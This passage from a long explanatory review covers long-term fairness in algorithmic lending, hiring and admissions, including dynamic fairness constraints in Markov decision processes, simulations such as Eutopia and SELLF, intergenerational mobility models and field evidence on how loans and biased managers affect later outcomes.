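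An employer that assesses several skills has more freedom. If applicants can learn only some of the skills, the employer can give those more weight when it assesses A, so that members of A learn more. It can then adjust the weights on the other skills until the error rates match, without changing what anyone chooses to learn. Somerstep and colleagues prove that many suitable policies exist if there are enough skills of both kinds. The proof assumes normally distributed skills, a particular formula for training costs, and only one source of disadvantage, either lower initial skills or higher costs. In a simulation with both disadvantages, their algorithm came close to satisfying the criteria at the same time.

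The result falls short of the promised reform without unequal treatment. The employer weighs the same answers differently depending on the applicant's group, which many applicants would call unequal treatment and the law may forbid. The employer also has to know how people will respond. The theorem guarantees that the groups can become equally qualified, but not that both will be highly qualified.

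### Changing the rule, the cost or the test

In the example with three hiring rules, group A was stuck with 30% of its members qualified and an incentive of $3,000. Any one of three interventions could raise the incentive to $4,000, and 60% would then train.

| Intervention | Change for group A | Who bears the initial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cut-off | Middle rule instead of strict | The employer, through more unqualified hires |
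| Subsidise training | $1,000 for each person who trains | The funder, half of whose money goes to people who would have trained anyway |
| Improve the test | Strict rule accepts 50% of qualified people instead of 40% | Whoever develops the test |

Changing the cut-off is the easiest option to require by law, but it can backfire if the new cut-off is too low. A subsidy doesn't reduce the advantage of being qualified, and it can be temporary. Once employers see that 60% of group A is qualified, they switch to the middle rule, which keeps the incentive at $4,000 without the subsidy.

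Subsidising real training also avoids the stricter cut-offs that a subsidy for gaming can bring. Liu and colleagues prove that lower training costs always create an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, even when the test is imperfect, though the population may not reach it. In their simulation, moderate subsidies for Black borrowers raised that group's qualification rate, while very large ones made the rate cycle and lowered its average. Large subsidies also reduced investment among other groups when the lender used one rule for everyone.

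An accurate enough test removes the trap. Suppose a test rejects at most 2% of qualified people and accepts at most 2% of unqualified people, and between 10% and 90% of a group is qualified at the start. Under further conditions on training costs, Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that the group ends up at least as qualified as it would be if training earned people 80% of the prize. Few real tests are that accurate, and selective labels make it hard to measure how many qualified people a test rejects.

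An employer that sees few qualified applicants from a group needs to know what training costs people in that group and how often those who have trained fail its test. A more accurate test doesn't help people who can't afford training, and a training subsidy does little for people whose skills the test doesn't detect.

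## Can a decision-maker learn a policy that stays fair?

In simulations, a decision-maker can learn a policy that stays fair if it targets the right quantity and knows how people respond to its decisions, though this usually reduces profit. Most of the models so far set a cut-off, quota or subsidy and then track how the population changes. The methods in this section start with the population the decision-maker wants and search for decisions that lead to it.

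### Lending as a Markov decision process

Most of these methods use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one after another. For a bank, it has four parts:

- The state is an applicant's score and group.
- The action is to lend or refuse.
- The transition probabilities give her chance of having each score next round, given her present score and the bank's action.
- The reward is the bank's profit or loss.

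The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the score has to include everything in the applicant's history that matters. A policy gives the probability of lending in each state. The bank looks for the policy with the highest total discounted reward. A reward t rounds away counts at γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Looking further ahead can change who gets a loan. An applicant in an earlier example had a 70% chance of repaying, and repaying would have raised that to 85% for the next loan. The bank gained 1 on a repayment and lost 4 on a default, so it expected to lose money on her over two rounds. Suppose instead that the bank keeps lending to her until she defaults, and γ is 0.9. Once she has repaid the first loan, her later loans are worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9 × 0.85), or about 1.06. The first loan is then worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.06, or about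 +0.17, so the bank makes it. If γ is 0.8, the first loan is worth about −0.06, and the bank refuses her.

A patient bank thus makes some of the extra loans that a fairness rule would otherwise require, but nothing in its reward stops the groups from drifting apart. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, therefore add a separate reward for the applicant, such as 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Demographic parity then applies to the whole sequence, and this sum must be the same for both groups:

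(1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (group's approval rate in round t)

*Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) similarly requires the groups' total discounted rewards to be roughly equal. An older definition, from *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), only forbids favouring an action that has no long-term advantage. Wen and colleagues point out that the most profitable policy always satisfies this older definition.

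Discounted parity lets the bank choose when to treat a group well. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bank approves half of group B every year. The bank meets the constraint if it approves nobody in group A for six years and about 94% of group A every year after that.

### If the bank knows how people respond

Searching directly for the best fair policy is hard because changing the decisions also changes the later applicants. Wen and colleagues instead choose how often each combination of score and decision occurs over the discounted future. Profit and parity are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so linear programming can find the best frequencies quickly. Dividing the frequency of loans at a score of 620 by the frequency of that score gives the probability of lending there. The best fair policy may have to decide some cases at random.

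A test of the idea used a simulated population based on the FICO data, in which a refusal made people less able to repay later. The simulation had infinitely many states, so the test used a trial-and-error search instead of linear programming. The test allowed a gap of 0.10 between the groups' discounted approval rates.

| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
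| Parity, assuming the population never changes | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Parity over the whole sequence | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from the parity constraint itself. Planning for change reduced the gap from 0.14 to 0.10, but the reduction for equal opportunity was smaller, from 0.11 to 0.10.

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, aim at the final state instead of a discounted total. They look for a policy π under which each group s has a distribution of scores μₛ that satisfies

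μₛ = μₛPₛ(π)

Here Pₛ(π) is the table of probabilities of moving from one score to another under the policy. The equation means that another round of decisions leaves the distribution unchanged. The bank then adds its fairness condition, such as equal score distributions or equal true positive rates in that final state, and maximizes profit subject to it.

Suppose there are only two scores, high and low. The bank lends to everyone with a high score, and each round 10% of them default and drop to low. It also lends to some people with low scores, who move up if they repay. They repay with probability 0.6 in group B and 0.3 in group A. For 60% of each group to stay at the high score, equal numbers must move down and up:

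0.6 × 0.1 = 0.4 × (share of low scorers approved) × (chance of repaying)

The bank must therefore lend to a quarter of the low scorers in B and half of those in A. If 20% of A starts with high scores, that share rises to about 51% after five rounds and 58% after ten.

Rateike and colleagues add conditions that guarantee the same final state from any starting point. As in the simplest model of repeated decisions, a one-off subsidy then has no lasting effect, but changing the transition probabilities does. In one simulation, giving rejected people advice on how to qualify raised the final approval rate among people likely to repay from about 81% to 94%. The guarantee holds only if each person's prospects don't depend on how the rest of the group is doing, so it doesn't apply to the earlier model in which a group rose or fell depending on whether the decision-maker selected half of it.

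A fixed policy also gives applicants with the same features the same chance of a loan every year, which isn't true of a bank that keeps retraining.

### Learning the response from live decisions

If the bank doesn't know the transition probabilities, it can try to learn them while it lends. Wen and colleagues propose a simple method. The bank first gives everyone the same chance of a loan, whatever their score, and records what happens. It then estimates the probabilities from these records and uses them to compute a fair policy.

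The proof that this works requires a very large number of trial decisions. Suppose there are five possible scores and two groups, each applicant returns for ten rounds, rewards are at most 1, and the bank wants to be 95% sure of keeping the groups' average total approvals within 0.1 of each other. Even if the trial decisions cover every combination of score, group and decision equally, the formula gives about 460 billion applicants. This is a worst-case bound, so a real bank might need far fewer, but the proof gives no guarantee for the number of applicants a bank could actually have.

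Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, let the policy adapt throughout. Their algorithm estimates the long-run reward and fairness of different pairs of cut-offs, with a bonus for cut-offs it has rarely tried. If the results are too unfair, it gives fairness more weight in the next episode, which is a run of many rounds. They measure its regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) and its distortion (the amount by which it misses the fairness target). Both totals grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the average shortfall may take four times as many episodes. The proof requires a suitable mathematical description of the population, which they used a neural network to estimate before the experiments.

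In simulations, the algorithm led both groups to high qualification rates, while rules that considered only the current round let the groups diverge. In one setting, accepting many people lowered later qualification rates, so the algorithm rejected qualified people early on to keep later rates higher. A second method, which has no guarantee, steadily raises the weight on fairness from near zero in the first round to one in the last.

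Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a true test would require deploying a policy on real people, which they call "practically and ethically fraught". Applicants refused under a bad policy could lose years, and the test could not be restarted like a simulation to undo that harm.

### When people react to the policy itself

In an ordinary Markov decision process, refusing someone with a given score has the same possible consequences whatever the rest of the policy is. But people also react to the policy as a whole. A woman who has never applied for a loan may decide not to because the bank refuses most of the people she knows. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) therefore lets the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy. As in performative prediction, a policy is stable if it is the best one for the environment it creates.

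Repeated retraining can reach a stable policy, but according to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the existing proofs need strong assumptions about how sensitive the environment is. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for aiming only for stability, since a stable policy need not be the best one. It looks for the best policy instead.

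Palit and colleagues explain that expanding the state to include people's willingness to apply would not fully solve the problem, because the bank can't observe that willingness. Once a group has stopped applying, two policies can look identical in the bank's records while affecting that group differently.

### The Eutopia experiment

Palit and colleagues' simulator, Eutopia, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose starting wealth comes from census data. Each person has a fixed loan size and chance of default, and gains wealth by repaying. A group applies more often when it is richer than average. Each approval also raises the group's application rate, an effect that fades by 86% per unit of time. Both sexes follow the same application rule, but men start richer.

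The lender maximizes profit plus a weighted fairness term. It can measure fairness by each group's average wealth (outcomes) or true positive rate (opportunity). For either measure, it can aim to raise the sum for the two groups, raise the lower value, or reduce the difference. The weight on fairness rises while the lender violates the fairness constraint and falls once it complies.

Each lender trained for 1,000 episodes and then made loans for 3,000 more. The table shows results for lenders that account for people's reaction to the policy, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

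| Aim besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the wealth gap | 4.91 | 46.5 | 1.05 |
| Raise the poorer group's wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Raise total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |
| Reduce the gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Raise the lower true positive rate | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| Raise the sum of true positive rates | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |
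| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |

The lender that targeted the wealth gap almost closed it and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. The lender that targeted the gap in true positive rates ended up with results close to those of the lender that only maximized profit.

The equal-opportunity constraint stops affecting the lender's decisions because it covers only people who apply. Suppose 400 creditworthy men and 100 creditworthy women apply, and the lender approves 80% of each group. Equal opportunity holds, but men get 320 loans and women get 80. The men become richer and apply more often, which leaves the true positive rates unchanged. In Eutopia, the difference in approval rates fell to 0.01 early on, so the weight on fairness fell too and the lender went back to maximizing profit. Men eventually filed four times as many applications as women. The share of women who got a loan in an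 episode fell to 1.8%, while men's share kept rising.

A penalty on the wealth gap keeps working because it applies again whenever men pull ahead. But judging fairness by outcomes isn't enough. When the lender instead tried to raise the poorer group's wealth, women's wealth grew ten times as much as men's, and the final gap was the largest in the table.

The averages overstate how well two of the equal-opportunity lenders did. The gap of 208 has a standard deviation of 1,329 across the ten runs. If none of the ten gaps were negative, their standard deviation could be at most about 660. Women must therefore have finished ahead in some runs, giving negative gaps that offset large positive ones in the average. The result for the wealth-gap penalty is more reliable, since its growth ratio had a standard deviation of only 0.03.

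Palit and colleagues also credit the way the lender accounts for people's reactions. An ordinary learner with the same wealth-gap penalty ended with a gap of 745 and earned only 0.37 million. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ordinary learner trained in a simulator that reset everyone's wealth after each episode, while the lender that accounts for reactions trained under the conditions it later faced.

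### Learning when outcomes are missing

Eutopia calculates true positive rates from everyone's creditworthiness, but a real lender doesn't know the creditworthiness of people it refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues (2026) show that this problem, known as selective labels, can prevent a learning algorithm from correcting unfairness, as well as an audit from detecting it. The gap in equal opportunity is always zero when measured only among accepted people, so penalizing it never changes the policy. Under other fairness criteria, the algorithm can eliminate the measured gap by accepting similar people from each group, regardless of how the rest of the groups differ.

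A lender could fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in these can hide a gap too. If it compares the groups' shares of qualified people, then

measured gap = true gap + difference between the groups in (rejection rate × prediction error)

Suppose 60% of group B and 50% of group A are qualified. The lender rejects half of A and overestimates the share of qualified people among those rejected by 20 points. This raises the measured share of qualified people in A by 10 points, to 60%. If the predictions for B are correct, the true gap of 10 points disappears from the records.

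The researchers' algorithm, SELLF, deals with this in three ways:

1. It trains its predictions on accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble rejected ones. If it accepts one in ten people with a certain score, each of them stands in for nine rejected people.
2. It penalises the policy when the measured gap exceeds half the permitted limit, leaving the other half for prediction error.
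3. It penalises policies that make accepted and rejected people too different, which leads it to accept some riskier applicants and learn from them.

In a lending simulation with ten credit levels, the permitted gap in true positive rates was 0.05. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money.

| Learner | True gap | Gain on the starting 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.38 | 625 |
| Three fairness methods that see accepted people only | 0.30–0.41 | 627–630 |
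| One of those methods, shown the true gap | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |

SELLF was at least as fair as the learner that saw the true gap, and it earned more despite having less information, so that learner can't have found the best possible policy. SELLF gave up about 60% of the profit. The published totals, 1,246 and 1,625, make this loss look smaller because they include the starting money.

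The other simulations were harder. In school admissions, where the aim was for the groups to be equally qualified, SELLF and the better-informed learner both ended with a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the learner that ignored fairness. In a simulation of bail decisions, no learner finished with more than the 1,000 it started with, and it could have kept that amount by jailing everyone.

The theory requires that every applicant has had some chance of acceptance, which rules out a strict cut-off. A version of SELLF that always refused the applicants it rated lowest still kept the lending gap at 0.05, so the method can still work when this requirement is mildly violated.

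### Are these policies only as good as the simulation?

The main objection is that these policies rely on responses that researchers assumed. Wen and colleagues set several of theirs by intuition. In the example with two scores, if low scorers in group A actually repay 20% of the time instead of 30%, the same policy leaves 50% of A at the high score in the long run instead of 60%, and the groups never become equal. In a 2023 workshop version of their paper, Rateike, Valera and Forré compared policies under different assumed reactions to a refusal and found that the choice of reaction could significantly change the final outcome.

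A decision-maker can estimate people's responses from past data. Rateike and colleagues tested this on a simulated history based on 5,278 COMPAS records, allowing a gap in true positive rates of up to 0.01. The final gap was 0.009 with the true dynamics but 0.070 with estimated dynamics. The decision-maker's utility was almost the same in both cases, so it would not have revealed the larger gap. Updating the estimates over ten further rounds reduced the gap to 0.010. But reoffending data often takes two years to collect, so ten rounds could take twenty years, and the method assumes that people's responses stay the same throughout.

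Palit and colleagues present Eutopia as a way to compare objectives, not as a forecast. That is reasonable for their finding about equal opportunity, because explaining it requires only that richer groups apply more. But Eutopia doesn't give us reason to expect that a real lender would close the wealth gap by giving up a third of its profit, especially since defaults in Eutopia never make anyone poorer.

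A wrong model of how decisions change scores can do more damage than no model, although ignoring those changes isn't neutral either. In the one-round example, the bank that underestimated the harm of a default lowered the scores it meant to raise. A bank can limit this risk by comparing its forecasts with what happens. In the example with two scores, it would expect group A's share of high scores to rise from 20% to 30% in the first round. If low scorers repay only 20% of the time, the share rises only to 26%, and the bank can revise its policy before the error builds up. To compare forecasts with results, it needs later scores for the people it refused as well as for its borrowers.

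## Should people today bear a cost so that later groups are more equal?

There is a good case for asking people today to bear a modest burden when it brings lasting gains and doesn't fall on a few people who get nothing in return. Researchers can use models to estimate those gains under stated assumptions, but not to decide how much a rejected applicant should have to give up for people who aren't born yet.

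Suppose a university has one place left and two applicants. A woman from a poor family has a 48% chance of graduating, and a man from a richer family has a 60% chance. A university that wants the most graduates this year admits him. But if she graduates, her children will grow up in a better-off family, while his children will do so whether or not he gets the place.

### Counting the next generation

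*Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) studies this choice for a whole society. Group A is disadvantaged and group B is advantaged, but ability a is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both. Someone who gets the opportunity succeeds with probability σa in group A and σa + τ in group B, where σ is the weight on ability and τ is the benefit of a good start. If a member of A succeeds, her child starts life in B. The planner who allocates the opportunities values successes and gives no separate weight to equality.

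A planner who cares only about the present generation applies the same cut-off to everyone's chance of success. If σ is 0.6, τ is 0.3 and the cut-off is 48%, members of A need an ability of 0.8, while members of B need only 0.3. The planner gives A no priority, because a success counts the same whoever achieves it.

The example now adds one more generation. The woman has an ability of 0.8 and the man 0.5. Each will have one child, and both children will get a place. A child of average ability succeeds with probability 0.3 after starting in A and 0.6 after starting in B.

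| Who gets the place now | Expected successes now | Expected successes among the two children |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0.48 | 1.044 |
| The man | 0.60 | 0.900 |

Admitting the woman reduces successes by 0.12 now and adds 0.144 in the next generation. If a success in the next generation counts for γ of one today, the planner does better by admitting her when 0.144γ > 0.12, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.83.

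With 30 years to a generation, a γ of 0.83 is a discount rate of only 0.6% a year. At 3% a year, γ is 0.41 and the man gets the place. The choice also depends on how many generations the planner counts. If the planner counts all of them, and every child gets a place, the choice flips at a γ of 0.53, or about 2.2% a year. The gain doesn't last forever, because some of the woman's descendants would have moved up anyway.

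A shortage of places can reverse the result. If each child had only a 50% chance of a place, the gain in the two-generation example would fall to 0.072γ, too little to justify admitting the woman at any discount factor up to 1.

### When the priority stops

Heidari and Kleinberg prove that the planner uses a lower cut-off for group A only while A's share of the population is above

1 − (ασ/2τ) × (1 + √(1 + 2τγ/(1 − γ)))

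Here α is the share of people who can have the opportunity, and the result can't go below 0 or above 1 − α. With α = 0.3 and the same σ and τ, the tipping point is 32% when γ is 0.5, 15% when γ is 0.8, and 0% when γ is 0.9.

In the first two cases, which they call temporary affirmative action, the policy ends when group B has become large enough to fill every place with people more likely to succeed than anyone in A. The name suggests that the policy has done its job by then, but with γ at 0.8, up to 15% of society can stay disadvantaged, with no way up through this opportunity.

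The outcome can be worse if families fall out of the advantaged group more easily than they rise into it, because a planner who only counts successes may then do least where disadvantage is most widespread. In one computed example, such a planner leaves 60–80% of people disadvantaged when most of society starts that way, but finds it worthwhile to bring the share down to 30% or less when the disadvantaged group starts out smaller.

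The model also understates the risk to group A in lending, because it assumes that someone who tries and fails is no worse off. A borrower who defaults can lose more than she would have gained by repaying.

### What should be equal, and when?

Heidari and Kleinberg's planner maximizes the total, but a planner could have other aims. Suppose that, a generation from now, three policies would give two groups of equal size these average incomes (in thousands of dollars).

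| Policy | Group A | Group B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| Lower cut-off for A, for one generation | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Equal incomes, enforced permanently | 55 | 55 | 110 |

Someone who believes in treating people equally today would choose the first policy, whatever the later numbers are. Someone who wants the largest total would also choose it, but would switch to the second if that policy added another 6 to the total. The second policy is best for the worse-off group, and only the third gives the groups equal distributions later.

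That last aim is the Rawlsian one, which Valdrighi and colleagues compared with closing the gap. It concerns how well off the worst-off are in absolute terms, as *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out.

Group averages can also hide the people who are worst off. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, the lender that tried to raise the lower of the two groups' true positive rates ended with the second-smallest wealth gap, yet a quarter of men and a sixth of women never got a loan.

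For all of these aims except equal treatment, we also have to specify when they should be met, because a policy that is best for the worst-off in 2056 may be bad for the worst-off today.

### Starting from the goal

Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, argue that institutions should state an ethical aim in ordinary language before choosing a fairness criterion. They should then find a measure for that aim and model how each possible policy would change that measure over time. A static criterion such as demographic parity is useful if it helps change the conditions that made the groups unequal.

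Schwöbel and Remmers use the example of quotas for women on company boards. Norway requires 40%, and such laws usually give companies several years to comply. Companies can therefore treat demographic parity as a target to work towards and needn't meet it with every appointment. Schwöbel and Remmers add that a good intervention should eventually become unnecessary. If a company always needs the quota to keep its board balanced, the quota hasn't made it easier for women to compete.

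This gives regulators a practical test that a one-time audit lacks, because they can suspend a quota and see whether the balance lasts. In Coate and Loury's model, it would last in the benign outcome but not in the patronising one. But the approach needs a reliable forecast of a policy's effects, which Schwöbel and Remmers admit is hard to produce. A distant goal can also become an excuse for decades of unequal treatment, so it needs a deadline and interim checks. Schwöbel and Remmers think the approach suits governments better than companies, which usually plan for shorter periods.

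### When helping the worst-off first helps everyone

Sometimes the aims are compatible in the long run. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) compares two policies. One always helps the people with the lowest welfare, and the other helps those whose welfare would rise most right away. In the paper's model, people who get help gain welfare, and everyone else loses some through shocks such as illness or unemployment. Richer people gain more from help and lose less without it.

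Suppose a planner can help one of ten people each round. Help adds 20 to a poor person's welfare and 30 to a rich person's. Without help, a poor person loses 2 and a rich person loses 1. A policy that chooses a rich person soon settles on the same one every round. In the long run, that person gains 30 a round and the other nine are poor and lose 2 each, for an average gain of 1.2 per person. A policy that helps the worst-off person first gains less at the start, but it eventually lifts all ten out of poverty. After that, the person helped each round gains 30 and the other nine lose 1 each, for an average gain of 2.1.

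This works only if help can outpace the losses. With N people and help for M of them, the survival condition is

M × (smallest gain from help) > (N − M) × (largest loss without it)

In the example, 20 is greater than 9 × 2 = 18. If help added only 5 for a poor person and 8 for a rich one, no policy could keep everyone afloat. The group would then lose an average of 1.3 a round by helping the worst-off first, compared with 1.0 by concentrating on one person. Wu and colleagues call this the ruin condition. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) derives a similar division from ethical axioms. Its welfare criteria give more weight to the largest total in a crisis and to the worst-off in times of abundance.

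The theorem supports Rawls less than it first appears to. Wu and colleagues also prove that choosing people at random gives the same long-run growth as helping the worst-off first, though it takes longer to reach it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from spreading help around. The losing policy is also a short-sighted kind of utilitarianism, and a utilitarian who cared about total welfare over the whole period would reject it too.

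In a simulation that started from American household incomes, the policy of helping the worst-off first did worse than the other policy for the first few hundred rounds, then overtook it. If each round were a month, that would take decades. The starting incomes came from a survey, but the researchers chose the sizes of the gains and losses. When they made losses equal for rich and poor, the two policies did equally well.

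### How the price of fairness changes with time

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study how much profit a decision-maker loses by keeping the gap between two groups' average scores within a limit. They define the price of fairness as the share of the best possible profit that the decision-maker loses in the worst case over all possible populations.

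In a single round, a fairness rule can cost a lender nearly all its profit, even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose the rule forbids the gap between the groups' average scores from growing, and a bank's only profitable customers are 1% of group B. Lending to them would raise B's average score and widen the gap, so the bank must either refuse them or also make loss-making loans to group A. Either choice can wipe out its profit.

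Over many rounds, later profits can make up for the loss. Suppose the bank earns 1 per round from a borrower in B, while from a borrower in A it loses 0.5 in each of the first four rounds and earns 1 per round after that.

| Rounds counted | Profit from B alone | Profit from both | Price in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0% |

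After six rounds, profit alone would lead the bank to lend to both. Jabbari and Wang prove a general version of this for policies that select everyone whose score is expected to rise, even at an initial loss. In their simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, such a policy narrowed the gap between the groups. It also earned more than a short-sighted policy and two policies that constrained the gap in every round.

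Their totals don't discount later profits. In the example, a bank whose discount factor is below about 0.76 per round would never recover its losses. The theorems also hold only under favourable conditions. In one version, people who get selected almost never fail, and the policy keeps selecting only those who have succeeded so far. Both versions leave out anyone whose score would fall on average, and the permitted gap has to be wide enough to allow for these people. The price falls partly because it doesn't include these people, who are the hardest cases.

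### The person who pays

None of these results helps the man who lost his university place. A larger total doesn't compensate him, since the gains go to someone else's descendants. This is a form of a standard objection to utilitarianism, that it ignores the distinctness of individuals (*Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025). *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes Rawls, who accepted inequalities only if they bring "compensating benefits for everyone", and especially for the least advantaged.

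Requiring that no generation be made worse off can reduce a policy's total benefit. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example from climate policy. A carbon tax designed to maximise total welfare raises it by about 1.6%, but leaves the generations living through the transition worse off. A policy that leaves every generation in the model at least as well off as before raises total welfare by only about 0.42%, nearly three-quarters less.

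A different reply comes from Heidari and Kleinberg's model, in which the best policy never ranks a member of the disadvantaged group above a more able member of the advantaged one. The woman's ability is 0.8 and the man's is 0.5, and he has the better chance of graduating only because of his start in life. This reply is strong if places should go to the most able applicants, but weaker if they should go to the applicants most likely to succeed. Heidari and Kleinberg themselves say that the chance of success is the closest thing in their model to what an applicant deserves. A real university would also struggle to separate ability from advantage.

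The people who lose out aren't always advantaged. Yin and colleagues' algorithm rejected some qualified people early on, denying them places they had earned, and the method did not compensate them.

An institution can sometimes reduce the burden on the person who loses out instead of justifying it. If the university funds a second place, both applicants get in, and taxpayers or donors each pay a little. It can also offer the man a place the following year. Where the number of places is fixed, as on a company board, someone has to lose out, and the institution should be able to tell that person what the policy is meant to achieve and when it will end.

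## Has any of this been observed outside simulations?

Researchers have observed individual parts of the feedback loop in real banks, shops and workplaces. Evidence is much harder to find for the whole loop, in which an institution applies a fairness rule for years to a population that the rule is changing.

Most tests of the theory combine data about real people with simulated responses. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe their experiments as using "static real-world datasets with simulated dynamics". Public datasets rarely allow anything else, because few follow people for years after a decision or cover an institution that has tried more than one rule. Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) lacked open data, so they simulated the entire population in *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*.

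### What one loan does to the next

Some of the best field evidence comes from comparing applicants just above a cut-off with those just below it. The two groups are nearly the same, so later differences between them probably come from the decision. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

A bank in Paraguay, Banco Familiar, offered one-year loans of up to $450, at about 40% interest, to people who couldn't prove their income. An algorithm approved everyone whose predicted probability of late payment was at most 19.6%, and loan officers had no say. *Does Formal Credit Lead to More Financial Inclusion or Distress?* (Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,060 applicants within 0.4 percentage points of that cut-off. Two to three years later, lenders had checked the credit records of approved applicants more often than those of rejected applicants, usually a sign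 that someone has applied for credit. But approved applicants also had lower credit scores, and more of them had a default on record. Their lower scores did not necessarily mean they were worse off, because in a small survey they reported paying less for credit and coping better with financial shocks.

In their one-round lending model, Liu and colleagues assumed that any loan a bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. But Banco Familiar set its cut-off at the highest risk that was still profitable, and loan offers at that cut-off lowered scores on average. A bank that cares only about profit may therefore damage the scores of its riskiest customers even when no fairness rule applies.

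The study tests an algorithm's real decisions, but only for people near the cut-off. These are the people a slightly more lenient rule would add, so the finding is useful for judging small changes but much less useful for judging a parity rule that moves the cut-off a long way. The finding is also statistically fragile, because the bank rounded its predictions and the comparison uses only eight distinct values.

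The average combines different effects on two groups. People who had dealt with lenders before ended up with more defaults and worse scores, while newcomers seem to have avoided this harm. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* reports the same split in a randomised study of an American loan designed to build credit scores. The loan had no average effect on scores, but people who already had debts did worse and people without debts did better. Kovrijnykh, Livshits and Zetlin-Jones, in *Building Credit Histories*, find that when someone new to credit opens a card, their existing card companies raise their limits, and that the effect is much weaker for established borrowers. In the lending models, everyone with the same score has the same expected gain, but in practice extra lending probably helps a group more if its scores are low because its members have short credit histories than if they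 are low because its members have missed payments.

A loan can also lower a credit score before the borrower has missed a payment. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2016), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, studied 51,355 first-time applicants to a British lender that charged more than 700% a year. Human loan officers made the decisions, and applicants got a strict or a lenient one more or less by chance, so the study could separate the effect of the loan from differences between people who borrow and people who don't. Taking the loan lowered the average borrower's score by 4.7% within the same quarter, although repayment had not worsened. These borrowers later applied for more credit, got no more of it from ordinary lenders, and defaulted more often.

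Among applicants whose scores were already very low, the loan didn't change the score and had no measurable effect on the default rate. Liberman and colleagues conclude that the harm came from the loss of reputation rather than the burden of repayment. If they are right, a mark on a person's record can cause the defaults it was supposed to predict. But the two groups of borrowers may differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

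Business loans look more clearly beneficial. Fracassi, Garmaise and colleagues (2013), in *How Much does Credit Matter for Small Business Success*, used data from an American lender that reviewed applications partly by algorithm. Start-ups that received a loan were much more likely to survive, earned more and created more jobs. Fringuellotti, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that business owners whose applications a bank accepted had incomes more than 10% higher five years later than those it denied. Most of the effect came from gains among poorer applicants, and within that group it was larger for firms owned by women and firms in low-income regions. These findings support the idea that a loan can improve borrowers' later prospects, and that it helps some groups more than others. Neither study examines a lender that had to follow a fairness rule.

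### Working for a manager who expects less

In Coate and Loury's model, employers' low expectations discourage people from training. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) tested a faster mechanism, in which a manager's expectations affect how people work that same day. The study followed 204 new cashiers in 34 French grocery stores over 4,371 working days. A computer program set the schedules and new cashiers couldn't request changes, so chance largely determined which manager they worked under. The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly a person links North African names with words for bad workers.

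The table gives the effect on minority cashiers, compared with other cashiers, of a manager whose bias was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Days absent | 1.6% | +1.0 percentage point |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |
| Minutes worked beyond schedule | about 0 | −3.3 |

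Dislike doesn't seem to be the cause, since minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them. But the cashiers were less likely to remember those managers afterwards, which suggests that the managers had spent less time with them.

Over all days, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well, but under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain had been holding minority applicants to a higher standard because biased managers lowered minority cashiers' average performance. An employer that trained a hiring model on these records would see the two groups performing equally well and find no reason in the data to lower that standard.

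The experiment involved human managers. Software that only sorts applications doesn't supervise anyone, so the effect would reach an algorithm mainly through its training data. The researchers didn't know which cashiers got a second contract, so they observed the drop in performance but not whether anyone lost a job because of it. The managers took the bias test about 17 months after the working days studied. The test is also noisy, so the true effects are probably larger than the measured ones.

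### After the regulation ended

Hu and Chen's temporary hiring rule, like the benign outcome of a quota, depends on progress continuing after the rule ends. American federal contracting allows a test of this. From 1965, an executive order required firms with sizeable government contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. The requirement ended when a firm stopped being a contractor.

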